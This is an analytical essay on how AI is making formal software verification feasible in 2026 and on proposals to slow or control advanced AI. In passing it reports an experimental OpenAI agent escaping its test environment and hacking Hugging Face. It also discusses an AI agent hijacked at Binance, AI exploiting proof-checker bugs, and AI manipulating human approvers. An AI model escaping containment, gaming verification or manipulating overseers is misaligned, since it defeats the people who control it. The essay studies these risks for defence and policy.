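The AI tool, one of Binance's own, is a more promising target for verification. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that it was the only new element in the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. ARIA assumes that attackers can take over an agent, and its proposed runtime for agents aims to limit what they gain by doing so.

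Whether such a runtime would have prevented the theft depends on the tool's permissions. If the tool could only read error reports, a verified runtime would stop a hijacker from using it to change code or move money. But if the tool could also approve software changes or payments, a hijacker could use it to approve them without violating the specification. Binance could have required two people to approve any large transfer, and a proof could show that no program can bypass that rule. But attackers who had spent months deceiving staff might still have deceived both people.

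Many companies face the same choice, because an agent with few permissions is safer but less useful. As companies give agents more work, they will tend to give them more access, so a proof that an agent stays within its permissions will rule out fewer actions.

### Harm without a break-in

ARIA's own rough estimate is that only 30–40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that need no phishing, other deception or tampering with suppliers. Even perfect software would leave most of the cost in place if the other attacks continued as before. The estimate also covers only cyberattacks. Somebody who uses AI to design a biological virus does not have to break into any computer, unless the machines that make DNA block the order. An AI can use correctly working software to persuade people to support a coup or hand over money. A verified firewall would not stop an AI agent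 that a utility has put in charge of its pumps, because the agent is authorised to control them.

ARIA replies that other attacks are real and require several layers of protection. Removing software flaws would let security staff concentrate on those attacks and make a successful attack more expensive. This is a reasonable answer for attacks that combine deception with a software flaw. A stolen password may give an attacker access to one ordinary account, and a flaw in the operating system may then give the attacker control of the whole machine. Claude Mythos Preview found several such flaws in Linux. Removing them would also reduce the harm from stolen passwords, so the benefit could be larger than ARIA's 30–40 per cent suggests.

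It could also be smaller, because attackers who can no longer use software flaws may switch to deceiving people. How much that matters depends on how much time and effort deception takes. HACMS focused on remote attacks because they can hit many targets at once, whereas preparing the Binance theft took months. If deception stays that slow, forcing attackers to rely on it would protect thousands of small water companies that are not worth months of effort. But much of that protection disappears if AI can hold convincing sham interviews with thousands of employees at the same time.

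## Late 2026: how much software AI can now prove correct

ARIA's plan depends on AI making proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, published strong evidence that this is happening. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), whereas proving seL4 correct had taken 11 person-years.

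Five months earlier, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a thesis that Max Tegmark supervised, still described verified code as so expensive that companies rarely used it in production. Yao explained that recent benchmarks measure whether a model can turn a specification into a program with a machine-checked proof. The libraries were harder than these benchmarks in one respect, because the code already existed and its programmers had written it without proofs in mind. The HACMS researchers had advised against trying to verify such code. But the property to prove was much simpler than a full specification.

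### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

A *fuzz test* feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and records any that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. Each test has an *entry point*, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for instance as an image to decode. A program that passes the test may still crash on an input that wasn't tried.

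Anthropic and Theorem kept the entry points but replaced the random inputs with a claim about all inputs up to a certain size:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not, such as the bytes just past the end of a list. An assertion is a check that programmers write into the code, for example that a length is never negative.

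The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tried 10,000 inputs a second for ten years would test about three trillion, a 13-digit number.

Starting from fuzz tests avoids much of the specification problem, because the same short definition of failure works for every library and somebody had already chosen which functions to test. But the theorem has the same gaps as the test, so it does not cover functions that no entry point calls or settings that the test never uses.

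The proofs are about compiled code, meaning the instructions that the processor runs, and not about the C code that programmers write. They take five steps:

1. Engineers compile the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions.
2. A formal model defines what each instruction does to the processor and its memory, and how the Linux operating system responds to the program's requests.
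3. Within this model, the expected outcome of the fuzz test becomes a precise mathematical statement about the program.
4. Claude writes a proof of the statement for Rocq, a widely used proof assistant.
5. Rocq's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it.

This way, nobody has to trust the compiler. The method also suits old software, because developers do not have to rewrite it in a language designed for verification, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) points out. That could eventually help operators of power stations and waterworks, who can rarely replace their control programs, but somebody would first need to model the processors in their equipment.

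### How a failed proof reveals a bug

Proofs like these work much like the one for the pump. The prover looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

Suppose a simplified, hypothetical program decompresses files and keeps a counter of the free bytes left in its output area. For each block of data, it writes k bytes and subtracts k from the counter. To show that the program never writes outside the area, Claude would prove that the counter always equals the actual space left. Each subtraction preserves this condition as long as k is no larger than the counter, so the proof succeeds if the program checks this before writing.

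If the program does not check the size of k, Claude has to prove that k is never too large, which nothing in the code implies. Suppose three bytes are free and the next block has five. An unsigned 32-bit counter cannot hold a negative number, so 3 − 5 comes out as 4,294,967,294. The program then treats about four gigabytes as free and keeps writing over whatever lies beyond the output area. An attacker who chooses the contents of the file may be able to use this to take control of the program.

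A failed proof does not always mean there is a bug, because the statement may be true but hard to prove. An input that crashes the program confirms a bug. When Claude found a real bug, it corrected the code and proved the new version safe. It failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications.

Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared corrections for them. A Russian-language news report, *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО*, lists several:

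- a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted range, as in the example above;
- an error in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory;
- a read outside the permitted range that depended on the order of operations on files;
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files;
- a logic error that let somebody get round a restriction on loading files.

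Years of fuzzing can miss a bug like the one in the image decoder because fuzzers mostly use small inputs, which a computer can test much faster. They almost never reach an error that needs a 64 MB input.

For most users, these corrections matter more now than the proofs, because a corrected library is safer on any processor, while the proofs apply only to the RISC-V version.

### 33 lines of proof for each instruction

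Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in total. OpenNET reports that one program has 18,000 instructions and about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

That is longer than the whole proof of seL4, even though seL4's proof establishes full correctness and most of Claude's proofs show only that a program does not crash. Part of the difference in length comes from working with machine code, where one line of C can become many instructions.

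People no longer have to write or even read the proofs, but computers still have to produce and check them. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, a program with ten million instructions would need 330 million lines, nearly twice as many as all 239 proofs combined. The true figure could be higher, because the parts of a large program affect one another, or lower, if many programs can share proofs about the same parts. Anthropic expects better models and reused proofs to make verification much cheaper.

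*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes two kinds of bet for funders. One is to verify widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines with existing or emerging AI tools, and to plan from the start how people will adopt the results. The other is to improve AI until it can verify programs of more than a million lines, which is riskier but could achieve much more. Claude's proofs are good evidence for the first bet but provide little evidence about the second, since the programs were small and Claude verified them one at a time.

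### From a model processor to real ones

The proofs cover programs that run a single *thread*, or sequence of instructions. Most large programs run several threads at once, and two threads can corrupt data by changing it at the same time. The programs were also *statically linked*, meaning each carried its own copy of all the library code it used. An ordinary program usually loads shared libraries from the computer when it starts. Each program had a fixed amount of memory, and the model did not include hardware faults.

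Few people use the libraries in this form. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the processor families in most computers and phones, and load glibc, a standard C library. Their programs used musl, a much simpler alternative.

A week later the security company Zellic published a proof for the more common setting. Leip (2026) believes it is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program that uses glibc (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Zellic and its partner V12 began the work in mid-September, using frontier models guided by human experts.

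Even a tiny program is complicated here, because glibc does a lot of work before the program's own code begins. On x86, it typically executes about ten times as many different instructions during this startup as musl does on RISC-V. One startup task is comparing two pieces of text, which takes musl 14 instructions, including four branches. The version glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed. Zellic had to prove things about all of this startup code before it could prove anything about the program itself.

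The theorem is that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may still crash earlier, while glibc is setting up, but the theorem limits what the program can do before the crash, including what it can write to the screen. Zellic also assumed that the program runs on one particular processor, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

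In *AlphaProof Code*, Google DeepMind's Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that a program built on libsignal, the main code library of the messaging service Signal, keeps messages secret. They worked with machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit version of ARM.

| | Open-source libraries | Signal | x86 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | 22 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
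| **Scope** | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | One small program that sets up sessions and exchanges messages | Complete runs of a program that uses glibc |
| **Processor** | Modelled RISC-V | Modelled AArch64 | Model of one particular x86 processor |
| **Main result** | No crashes for inputs under 64 MB | Messages stay secret and authentic | Every run that reaches the main code ends as specified |
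| **Proof checker** | Rocq | Lean | Lean |
| **Time taken** | A few weeks | Four weeks | About six weeks to the first release |

Nobody has yet combined the breadth of the first project with the realistic setting of the third. But three groups produced these results within three weeks of each other, on three kinds of processor, so the progress does not depend on one company's methods.

The results also support Dalrymple's reason for cancelling ARIA's machine-learning grant. Within a year of his decision, companies had developed the capabilities needed for proofs about software.

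### Proving more than the absence of crashes

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers or send a password to a stranger. Ruling out these failures requires a specification of what the program should do, which fuzz tests do not provide.

Anthropic and Theorem tried this in two cases. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. This was a favourable case because engineers had agreed on the standard decades ago.

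In the second, Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof covers every program in that part of the language, but the description itself could be wrong, so the researchers had to check it by sampling. They ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases. The roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

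For Signal, an AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and a proof counted only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. This check is Dalrymple's gatekeeper applied to proofs instead of actions. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and the model of the processor. At 200 lines an hour, an auditor would need about 130 hours to read the trusted lines and more than 30,000 hours to read the proofs.

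Among other properties, the agents proved *forward secrecy*, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and *post-compromise security*, which means a conversation can become secure again after a theft. Most of these results limit what an attacker with an ordinary computer can achieve, under stated assumptions about the encryption. A separate proof covers a future attacker with a quantum computer, but it shows only that the first exchange of keys stays secret. This proof is also *symbolic*, which means it assumes the encryption is unbreakable and checks for flaws in how the program uses it.

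A specification can be so weak that faulty code satisfies it. To test for this, the researchers put two old bugs back into the program and proved that each one broke a security theorem, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). This is a good check, though two bugs are a small sample.

The proofs leave out parts of libsignal, including the code that generates keys. This is a serious gap, because an attacker who can predict the keys can read the messages even if the rest of the code works correctly.

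In 2024 Dickson argued that AI would get better at proofs but not at the modelling and specification that have to come first. The Signal work is evidence against that claim for software, since an agent wrote specifications for a complicated security protocol. But people guided the agent, and Signal's designers had already worked out what the protocol should achieve. A utility that wants to verify a control program from the 1990s may have no description of what the program should do.

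### Bugs underneath the proof

A proof that stops above the machine code can miss errors in the code beneath the program. In a separate project, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of zlib in the language Lean, and proved it correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing with a fuzzer then revealed a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory. The error was in the Lean *runtime*, the code that manages memory for Lean programs while they run.

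The proof was still valid. It covered lean-zip as Lean's logic describes it and assumed that the runtime would execute the program correctly. Nobody had verified the runtime, which was part of the trusted base. A bug in the runtime can also affect other Lean programs, with or without proofs.

Verifying the compiled code would have helped, because it includes the runtime's instructions. If one of those instructions wrote outside the permitted memory, the proof would fail. Leip gives this as a main reason for working with machine code, since less has to be trusted without proof. The models of the processor and the operating system must still be trusted, but many programs can share them, so it is worth having experts examine them closely.

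The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed that a bug in Lean let a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. Claude's genuine proof, which Anthropic had announced earlier, took 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it.

Such flaws mattered less when people wrote proofs by hand, since few mathematicians would try to exploit them. If an AI agent exploited one, nobody would notice by reading 600,000 lines. Adding a second, independently written checker makes a successful exploit less likely, but the false disproof of July 2026 passed two such checkers.

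### The new bottleneck

Verification experts now worry more about specifications than about proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Cherny used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's software packages in formal languages, mainly Lean. This led to 16 sets of corrections, some for bugs that depend on the timing of events.

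Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs but does not show that the code is correct. Claude had written its own description of the software, and a proof about a description applies to the software only if the two match. If Claude misunderstood a feature, the mistake could appear in both the description and the specification, and the proof would still succeed. They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells this kind of expertise, but the Python interpreter and the Signal program both support their conclusion.

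Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but objects to the label "formally verified". People use it to mean many different things, and hearing it does not give Keles much confidence that a system works. Among the projects of late 2026, the label could fairly describe both a messaging program that keeps its messages secret and an image library that never crashes on inputs under 64 MB but may still decode every image wrongly.

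For infrastructure, the label would need to come with at least the property that was proved, the exact version of the program, the processor it runs on and the assumptions behind the proof. ARIA already asks its applicants for most of this.

### Proof and attack

AI has also become much better at attacking software. Anthropic tested how often its models could turn a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the processor in 29 more attempts.

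By May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*). Many of the flagged vulnerabilities may turn out to be harmless or mistaken. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now confirming, reporting and fixing the flaws.

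Proofs cover much less software than crash testing does. Anthropic regularly runs its models against about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects to see what they can crash. The 239 entry points with proofs would be about 3 per cent of that number, and they come from about an eighth as many projects. OSS-Fuzz covers only a small part of the world's software and leaves out most of the programs that run industrial equipment.

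A proof that a program never misuses memory remains valid when a more capable model appears, provided that its assumptions hold. These numbers don't reflect that advantage. Defenders who rely on finding bugs have to search all their software again for each such model, because it may find bugs the last one missed. However, a proof lasts only until somebody changes the program. Popular libraries change often, so their developers would need a new proof for each release, at a price that volunteers can afford.

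At the end of 2026, attackers are still well ahead of defenders across software as a whole. Defenders have a realistic chance of using proof to catch up first in small components that many systems share and that change slowly, such as file-reading libraries, encryption protocols and the firewall that Dalrymple suggested. ARIA chose to fund these same components. For programs with millions of lines of code and many threads, defenders will rely on finding and fixing bugs for some time.

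## October 2025 to December 2026: advocates who still ask for a slowdown

In July 2026 Dalrymple argued on The Cognitive Revolution that the world could no longer plausibly coordinate on using AI safely. Two of his co-authors on the 2024 paper, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, still want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence until there is good evidence that it is safe. A third co-author, Steve Omohundro, would limit powerful AI through secure hardware and proof checkers. He once signed a letter asking for a pause, but his later proposals do not depend on one.

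### The statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published a short appeal backed by hundreds of public figures. The institute had asked for a six-month halt to AI training in March 2023, and Silicon Valley ignored it, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) recalled. This time the demand had no fixed end. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms every human at practically every mental task. Two conditions would have to hold before anyone lifted the prohibition:

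1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
2. "strong public buy-in".

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio among the statement's first signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice. Russell also signed, but it is unclear whether Omohundro or Dalrymple did. The statement later received more than 71,000 signatures.

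In a written comment quoted by The Daily Beast, Russell called the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The difference is small in the short term, because a ban that ends when a condition is met has the same effect as a licence that nobody can get until then. But a licence requires a standard and someone to judge whether it has been met, and the statement specifies neither. It does not say who would declare a consensus or who would enforce the ban.

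It also does not require proof. Scientists could reach a consensus because models had behaved well for years, the kind of evidence Dalrymple has come to accept. Companies could also keep improving their models up to the forbidden level, although nobody knows in advance which training run would cross it.

### Tegmark's tools

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to thrive alongside AGI that provably met human requirements, and expected this to become technically feasible "soon". For the coming years, Tegmark now wants people to hold off building superintelligence and get most of the benefits of AI from tools they can control. He is also less hopeful about feasibility. In a second talk called *Provably Safe AI*, published on 30 November 2025, he said that researchers were closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it. He has not publicly retracted the 2023 argument, and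 his technical method has hardly changed.

The 2023 paper cited forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2032. In the summer of 2026, Tegmark said in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that the leaders of AI companies mostly expected AGI within about two years. He was reporting their forecast, so it is unclear whether his own had changed.

Web Summit's *The 95% AI* summarises how he separates tools from dangerous systems by three powers: intelligence in some domain, generality and autonomy. A tool has only one or two of them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain. A self-driving car combines intelligence in one domain with autonomy, but it lacks generality, so it cannot design a drug. A system with all three powers could replace people entirely.

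All three powers on Tegmark's list come in degrees, so a regulator would have to decide how much of each is too much. The limit would also affect some technology that companies already have. For example, one experimental OpenAI agent had a good deal of all three powers. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the agent had spent four and a half days on a task, broken out of its test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and several others.

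Tegmark still wants the strongest neural networks to stay in the laboratory while people use verified programs that AI extracts from those networks, as he and Omohundro proposed in 2023. He now uses the term *vericoding* for work in which a person writes the specification and AI writes both the program and the proof.

In his group's tests, AI's success rate at proving existing programs correct rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded in 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but in 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The much larger proofs of late 2026 suggest that these figures are already out of date.

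The plan also needs a network's knowledge to fit into a program. Tegmark conjectures that more of it will fit as systems become more intelligent, because people can write down some of what they know and cats can write down none. He says that if Bengio invented a way to steer a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write it as code, which they would then verify, instead of putting him at the controls. That example suits his argument because engineers can specify a docking. They turned to neural networks for recognising faces because nobody could write down the rules, and a more intelligent network would not necessarily make those rules short enough to verify. Tegmark calls AlphaFold and self-driving cars tools, but both depend on networks that nobody has converted into verified code, so the label does not guarantee how they behave.

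To enforce all this, Tegmark would require AI companies to meet safety standards before they sell anything, as restaurants and drug makers must. He jokes that if an inspector found 18 rats in his kitchen, he could not sell a sandwich, but he could still release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds. He also wants a ban on recursive self-improvement.

A standard for products would not have applied to OpenAI's agent, which was an internal experiment. The red line would apply inside the laboratory, but only if inspectors could see what happens there. They would also need a definition of full self-improvement, which Tegmark describes as pressing a button and coming back later to find the next model finished. Companies already use models to help make their successors, so somebody would have to specify how much of the work people must still do. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the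 policy writer Dean Ball debated the ban with Tegmark, stressing competition, the value of experimentation and the practical obstacles.

### Russell's certificate

Russell's aims have changed least, but his view of buying time has changed. In 2023 he wanted governments around the world to set red lines for AI (Fortune, 2023), and he still does. He had supported the six-month pause so that "regulation can catch up" (quoted in Sharma, 2025). By September 2026 he was arguing against a slowdown without a safety requirement.

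He was answering *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Amodei compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes every driver slow down without stopping the race. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, common standards for the leading developers in democracies and, later, a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) summarises both sides.

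Russell thought the safety car was the wrong comparison. A new airliner flies only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Amodei's approach reminded him of Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests. Amodei also wrote that models above certain levels of capability should need certificates, and Russell agreed with him on that.

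Russell proposed limiting the risk of losing control over superintelligence to about one in 100 million a year. He said some company leaders put the risk at one in ten or one in five. According to Transformer, he had said in December 2025 that companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" and would not do so without regulation.

Even Dalrymple's optimistic estimate, a 5 per cent risk, is 0.5 per cent a year if spread evenly over ten years, or 500,000 times Russell's limit. A company could not show by observation alone that it had met the limit, because it would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure to be 95 per cent confident. It would need some kind of proof, and the proof's world model would have to be just as reliable. Nobody is close to producing such a proof for general-purpose AI. Requiring Russell's certificate would therefore cause a slowdown of unknown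 length, even if he prefers another term for it.

He does not expect anyone to define safety completely. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026) in January, he said that an aircraft is fairly simple, because it should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to, whereas general AI can do harm in countless ways. He would start with behaviour that is obviously unacceptable:

- copying itself without human permission;
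- pretending to be a human;
- advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons.

Before launch, a company would have to show that its system never does these things, and governments would refuse permission if the company could not. The first rule is the best suited to proof, because copying a program is a definite event that secure hardware could block. The third depends on the meaning of a conversation, which Ammann thought nobody could specify formally. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Russell had also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of harm.

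Like Tegmark, he wants companies to build narrow models in the meantime. He told Handelsblatt that protein-folding models were perhaps the most important result in AI in recent years and had little to do with AGI.

Russell's warnings about timing have become more urgent, though he gives few figures. In January he gave a 25 per cent chance that the breakthroughs needed for AGI would arrive before the investment bubble burst, which is his latest estimate on record. If the bubble burst first, the crash would presumably slow development without government action. By July he was describing a point at which the time left before people lose control is shorter than the time needed to solve the problem. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that most of the people Russell talked to thought the world had already passed that point.

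### Omohundro's contracts

Omohundro has not clearly revised his timeline or goals. In *Regulating AGI* (2025), he expected AGI by 2030, which falls between the two forecasts in the 2023 paper. In 2024, he and Goldhaber reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs within about two years, which turned out to be about right.

His essay argues that lawsuits cannot restrain AGI, because nobody can sue the maker of a harmful system without knowing who made it. He also rejects the usual remedy of having a person approve each decision, because people are too slow and an AI could bribe, blackmail or manipulate them. He says people should instead write the rules in advance and let machines do the checking.

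A *provable contract* is a set of such rules in a formal language, enforced by a gatekeeper on secure hardware or a blockchain. It extends the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction automatically. Suppose an AI manages a charity's money and may pay only approved suppliers, up to £10,000 a day. To pay a roofer £4,000, it has to prove that the roofer is on the list and that the day's total stays within the limit. The proof would be valid even if the roofer's invoice were fake, so the payment would go through.

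Writing the rules is the main work such a contract requires. Omohundro hopes that AI will translate textbooks and manuals into formal language. This typically makes a text four to ten times as long, so a 500-page safety manual would become 2,000 to 5,000 pages. Somebody would still have to check that the translation was right.

Many organizations would share responsibility for enforcement. A standards body such as NIST could publish contracts for common purposes, and governments would have to give them legal force. Cloud companies would record where each AI model came from and who had changed it. Social networks, software suppliers and makers of drones and robots would refuse models without such a record. Any company that did not do its part would make the rules possible to evade.

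In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted chips that would refuse to run unproved code. The 2025 essay focuses more on the places where AI acts, because people can already run open models on their own computers. Omohundro still sees a role for hardware. He wrote in an online comment that provably protected chips would allow "hard controls" on how much computing power an AI has and on whether it can copy itself. He was describing controls he expected to become possible, so they can't help a government that wants a limit now.

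### Whether it is too late

Dalrymple argued against a late pause, saying that attackers would keep the open models they already have while defenders lost the stronger AI they need. Omohundro answers this most directly, by proposing to control what the models can do in the world. This works for an order to a DNA laboratory or a command to a drone if the machine receiving it checks for a valid proof, but it does little against a model that writes malicious software to attack old computers that don't check.

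Russell complains that governments work hard to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, while companies spread AI as fast and as widely as possible. That is a reason to restrict future open models, but nobody can take back the ones already released. The October statement avoids part of this problem because it concerns AI that does not exist yet. A ban on superintelligence could succeed even if criminals kept using the models of 2026, although people would still need protection from such misuse in the meantime.

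Tegmark is much more optimistic about China than Dalrymple is. He told Democracy Now! that the Chinese government likes to be in control and would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. He added that China had recently cracked down on AI companions and requires labels on AI-generated content. He thought an agreement would be "quite easy" with enough political will, since Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter had made nuclear deals without trusting each other.

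Some Chinese experts support Tegmark. At an event with him, the researcher Zeng Yi said there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe, according to Pekingnology. But rules about companions and labels affect products and do not slow research. When American technology leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing dismissed the appeals as fear-mongering (Wilkins, 2026, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*). Chinese companies are also openly pursuing what Tegmark wants to forbid. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

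Tegmark and Russell describe the race differently, and the difference affects how much enforcement a slowdown needs. Tegmark says that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose, and so will everyone else. If governments believed this, each would hold back regardless of what its rival did. In Dalrymple's 2024 game, that happens only if the chance of an accident is above about 93 per cent. In The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Russell compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by racing even though all would be better off stopping. Warnings alone cannot end such a race, so he wants enforceable red lines, with international talks starting from principles that everyone already accepts.

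Russell says Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else did. One chief executive told him that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded that as the best case. Companies will do only a modest amount alone. Anthropic, for example, has promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for argument's sake that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models. The waiting periods would then total 84 days.

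A national law can bind every company in a country, but an agreement between countries needs somebody to verify compliance, and Tegmark's nuclear comparison is weaker on this point. Brezhnev and Carter's main treaty limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and the US Senate never ratified it. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is training. The joint paper proposed proofs that a data centre was respecting a cap. Omohundro's chips could supply these proofs, but governments would first have to get the chips into the data centres. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 scientists and senior AI employees asked the US government to support international work on tools, which do not exist yet, to "deliberately pace" AI.

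### What Washington and Beijing announced

Before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither the United States nor China was ready to slow down, but that they had plenty to discuss. The announcements since then support this view.

| 2026 | Announcement | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| September | US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | None; officials exchange views |
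| September | US–China channel for AI incidents | None; it concerns incidents, not training |
| October | Accord signed by the leaders of six US technology companies | Voluntary, and does not include China |
| November | "Joint guardrails" for AI | No published terms |
| November | People to stay involved in military decisions | None; it concerns how armed forces use AI |

Despite its name, the super intelligence dialogue is about AI in general. Stan (2026) explains in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The name therefore does not mean that the two governments are negotiating the ban that Russell and Bengio signed.

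World leaders at the United Nations had also called for restraint that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency required practical solutions. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced the voluntary accord instead, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

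His tone changed in November. The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported the understanding about military decisions. China's short official record adds little detail. Neither government has announced a cap on computing power, a ban on any kind of training or a right to inspect the other's laboratories. A binding slowdown would need at least one of these.

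The most encouraging sign for Tegmark was an article published days before the meeting in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.
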